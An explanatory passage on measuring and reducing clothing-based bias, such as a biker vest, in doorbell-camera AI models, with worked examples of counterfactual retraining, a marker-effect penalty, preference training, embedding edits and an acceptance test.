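The basics alone give 52.9%, so the full reports add 29.2 percentage points. The state's edits remove about 41% of that extra signal, and bc2's remove about 66%. These figures assume that the tool removes every detail it targets, but in a separate check of 1,067 reports, it left at least one targeted detail in 6.7%.

Clothing is one of the remaining clues, because bc2 doesn't remove it. The main results don't separate it from the others, so they can't show how much a description of someone's clothes reveals about race. But they suggest that if a doorbell hid only the vest, the helmet under the man's arm and the motorcycle at the curb would still identify him as a biker.

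A filter also has to cover the different terms people use for the same detail. The first version of bc2 left targeted details in 30% of reports, partly because it missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. A filter that deleted "biker vest" might miss "cut", many riders' word for the garment.

The study measured what a reader could guess about race from written reports. It did not test markers in pictures or whether prosecutors made fairer decisions. Walia and colleagues also note that if most people arrested in a county belong to one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may assume that every unidentified person does, and treat them all more harshly. A gray patch that appeared only over headscarves would be even worse, because it would reveal to the model who was wearing one. Software would have to cover the same area on every visitor.

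Hiding clothes can also remove details that users want. A blind homeowner, for example, may want to know that her visitor is wearing a leather vest. The maker could use the covered frame to decide on the alert and the full frame to write the description. The maker would then need to check the description separately for phrases like "gang vest".

### Training on matched pictures

Retraining tries to remove the association itself. Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *They're All Doctors*, did this for race and gender in CLIP, whose image encoder many multimodal models have reused.

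The researchers started with about 270 professions. A language model wrote some 8,300 captions that didn't mention race or gender, such as one about an architect reviewing blueprints. An image generator made three pictures for each caption. Other software then marked the person's face, hair, arms and legs and replaced them to vary skin color, gender, age and build, leaving the clothes, tools and background unchanged. This produced about 100,000 pictures.

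The team then trained CLIP to place the different versions of a picture close together. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the vectors for two versions of the same scene, the added loss is

lᵢⱼ = −log [exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ)]

The sum runs over every other picture in the training batch, and τ is a number that CLIP learns. The fraction is large when the two versions are closer to each other than to unrelated pictures. If it rises from 1/4 to 3/4, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.29. The full training loss adds this term to CLIP's ordinary one, which matches pictures to captions:

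L = β₁ L(captions) + β₀ L(versions)

As a last step, the researchers averaged the retrained model's weights with those of the original. To test the result, they searched a collection of real faces for each profession and measured how over-represented the most favored group was among the top 1,000 results. For one version of CLIP, this measure fell from 0.41 to 0.25 for race and from 0.26 to 0.13 for gender.

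The training lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects, from 68% to 61%, but the model was no worse at finding the right picture for a caption. Using a smaller share of the new weights, up to about 20%, reduced the bias by less but slightly improved ImageNet accuracy, so a developer can choose how to balance bias reduction against accuracy.

Most of the benefit apparently came from the balanced pictures rather than the new loss term. On a second collection of photographs, the race measure was 0.46 for the original CLIP, 0.41 after training on the new pictures with the ordinary loss alone, and 0.39 with both loss terms. A developer with limited time should probably use it to get better pictures.

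This method could make things worse for the man in the vest. Abdel Magid and colleagues deliberately trained CLIP to treat clothing as a legitimate clue, because a white coat helps to identify a doctor. A model trained to ignore skin color and use clothing might react more strongly to a biker vest. The researchers did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that a fix for race will also work for dress.

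A developer could reverse the procedure by changing the garment and keeping the body the same. It makes more sense to penalize a difference in the alert decision between the vest and jacket pictures, which leaves the rest of the model able to detect clothes. Training the model to give these pictures nearly identical vectors would stop it from detecting the vest at all.

### A penalty on the marker effect

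Let s(x, m) be the probability that the model sends an alert, where x is everything in the frame except the marker, and m is 1 with the marker and 0 without it. A suitable loss is

L = task loss + λ × average of [s(x, 1) − s(x, 0)]²

The task loss rewards correct alerts, and λ sets how much the marker effect counts. Squaring the difference stops opposite effects from canceling out.

Suppose the training set has four pictures of one man, two in a jacket and two in a vest. In each outfit, he rings the doorbell and waits in one picture and pries at the lock with a crowbar in the other. The model should alert only when he uses the crowbar. Before training, the alert probability is 0.1 when he waits in the jacket, 0.2 when he waits in the vest, and 0.9 in both crowbar pictures. The usual task loss is the average of −ln(probability of the correct decision), and λ is 10.

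| Alert probabilities (waiting in jacket, waiting in vest, crowbar in jacket, crowbar in vest) | Task loss | Penalty × 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 (before training) | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.185 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 (lower the vest) | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 (raise the jacket) | 0.164 | 0 | 0.164 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (ignore everything) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

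Lowering the vest score gives the best total because it removes the marker effect and makes the decision more accurate. Raising the jacket score also removes the effect but causes more false alerts. The last row shows how the penalty could eliminate real warnings. If λ were above about 112, a model that ignored everything would score better than the developer's original model.

The correct answers have to be based on what visitors did. If they came from old alerts, and owners had reported men in vests more often, the model would learn from the task loss the same bias that the penalty was meant to remove.

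### Rewarding reasons based on conduct

Developers also train models by showing them two answers and marking one as better. For a doorbell, the pairs might look like this:

| What the frame shows | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| A man in a biker vest rings and waits | "A visitor rang the bell and is waiting. No alert." | "A rough-looking biker is at the door. Alert." |
| He looks through the window beside the door | "Someone is looking in through the window. Alert." | "A gang member is watching the house. Alert." |
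| He pries at the lock | "Someone is prying at the lock with a crowbar. Alert." | "A man in a leather vest is at the door. No alert." |

In the window example, both answers send an alert, so the model can improve only by giving a better reason. The crowbar example helps preserve real warnings, because a model trained only on harmless bikers might learn not to send an alert when someone wears a vest. The developer should also include a version of each scene with a plain jacket.

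A common way to use such pairs is direct preference optimization, which has this loss:

L = −log σ(β [log r(preferred) − log r(rejected)])

Here r is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, divided by the probability it assigned before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly each pair counts. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

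The model might learn to write about conduct while still reacting to the vest. It could then alert on more bikers and always cite their conduct, which would be harder to detect than open prejudice. The pairs are therefore best used with the penalty on the marker effect, which applies to the decision itself.

The training also has to change the language model. Howard and colleagues replaced their pictures with text such as "You are looking at a picture of" a certain kind of person, and gave the same request to the language models underlying the five open multimodal models. The language models' toxicity gaps correlated with those of the full models, with coefficients between 0.50 and 0.77. Correcting only the image encoder would leave in place whatever the language model has learned about the word "biker".

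### Editing the model's internal representations

A developer can also alter a model's vectors as it runs, without retraining it. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared three methods of this general kind on CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open version trained on public web data, but tested only race and gender.

The simplest method, Bias Prompts, removes a direction from the caption vectors. To apply it to vests, a developer would find the direction a that separates captions about bikers from captions about other people, scale it to length 1, and subtract it from the caption c:

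c′ = c − (c · a) a

Suppose a is (1, 0) and the caption "a dangerous person" is (0.6, 0.8). A picture of a man in a jacket has the vector (0.2, 0.5), and a picture of him in a vest has the vector (0.5, 0.5). Their dot products with the caption are 0.52 for the jacket and 0.70 for the vest. The edit changes the caption to (0, 0.8), which makes both dot products 0.40.

The results on real faces were much less consistent. Al Sahili and colleagues measured how often CLIP matched faces to words related to crime. A gap of 0.5 means CLIP did this 50% more often for one group than for another. The figures for race are averages over pairs of groups.

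| Model | Gender gap | Race gap | Faces labeled criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP | 1.19 → 0.11 | 1.81 → 2.95 | 8% → 28% |
| Larger CLIP | 0.23 → 1.09 | 5.28 → 0.98 | 13% → 30% |

The edit nearly eliminated the smaller model's gender gap but widened its race gap, and it did the reverse in the larger model. Both models also labeled far more people criminal after the edit. The smaller model became fairer between men and women mainly by labeling far more of both criminal. The collection has equal numbers of men and women, so the model's figures imply that it labeled about 5% of one gender and 11% of the other criminal before the edit, and about 27% and 30% after it.

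Another method, SANER, trains a small extra layer so that the model's representation of a neutral word such as "person" is equally far from those of "man" and "woman". It cut the gender gap on crime words from 0.45 to 0.21 in a smaller OpenCLIP model but raised it from 2.18 to 2.84 in a larger one. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked on the model in a paper will work on the one used in a camera.

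Bias Prompts also leaves the image vectors unchanged, so the picture of the vest keeps the same vector even if CLIP's scores for the edited captions look neutral. The edit would have no effect on systems like LLaVA, which pass the image vectors to a language model and never use CLIP's captions.

To correct such a system, a developer would have to edit the vectors inside the language model as it processes the picture. The developer could average the difference between the vectors for the vest and jacket versions of many frames, then subtract that direction, as Bias Prompts does with captions. But that direction may also encode information the model needs to describe the vest, or other features that happened to differ between the pictures. Al Sahili and colleagues' results for CLIP give reason to expect side effects.

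Neutral answers can hide associations that appear elsewhere. Huang and colleagues found that models that refused direct questions about people still described them differently by race. A developer can look for leftover associations by checking whether the model's internal vectors for vest pictures are still closer to words like "criminal" than its vectors for jacket pictures are. If they are, a new instruction might bring the bias back. This wouldn't prove that the model is unfair, since it needs some representation of the stereotype to interpret a crime film.

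### An acceptance test

A developer should accept a remedy only if it reduces the marker effect without weakening warnings or making the model refuse more often. The limits below are examples, and a developer could reasonably choose others.

| Requirement | What to test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller marker effect | Counterfactual pairs with markers that the training didn't use | Effect on alerts below 1 percentage point in either direction |
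| Real threats still detected | Clips of break-ins, by people with and without markers | No more than 2 points fewer alerts |
| No rise in over-refusal | Harmless requests, such as describing the visitor | No more than 2 points more refusals, with or without the marker |
| No rise in false alerts | Harmless visitors in plain clothes | No more than 1 point more alerts |

The test must use markers that weren't in the training, because the model might have learned only that vests are harmless. If the training used vests and tattoos, the test should use turbans and piercings, preferably added with a different image editor. The break-in clips also need to show people with markers, because a model that had overcorrected might ignore a burglar in a hijab but still detect burglars in hoodies. A refusal to answer about a break-in counts as a missed warning.

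The false-alert requirement comes from Al Sahili and colleagues' result. Without this requirement, a model could pass by raising false alerts about everyone as often as it used to about bikers.

A small test could easily miss a real loss, so "no significant difference" isn't good enough. The developer should show that any loss is smaller than the limit. When the same clips go through the old and new models, the number needed is roughly

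n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

where d is the share of clips on which the two models disagree and m is the limit. The 1.645 gives a model whose true loss equals the limit only a 5% chance of passing. The 0.84 gives a model with no loss at all an 80% chance. If the models disagree on 4% of break-in clips and the limit is 2 points, the developer needs about 620 clips. The same formula works for the marker effect, with d as the share of pairs in which the marker changes the decision. If that is 2% and the limit is 1 point, each marker needs about 1,240 pairs, and twice as many markers need twice as many pairs.

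Those who want a model to weigh clothing can object that a vest might slightly help predict break-ins at real doors. Staged clips can't test this if actors in vests and actors in jackets break in equally often, because the vest then doesn't help predict a break-in and a model loses no accuracy by ignoring it. Only records of real visitors could show whether the same is true at real doors.
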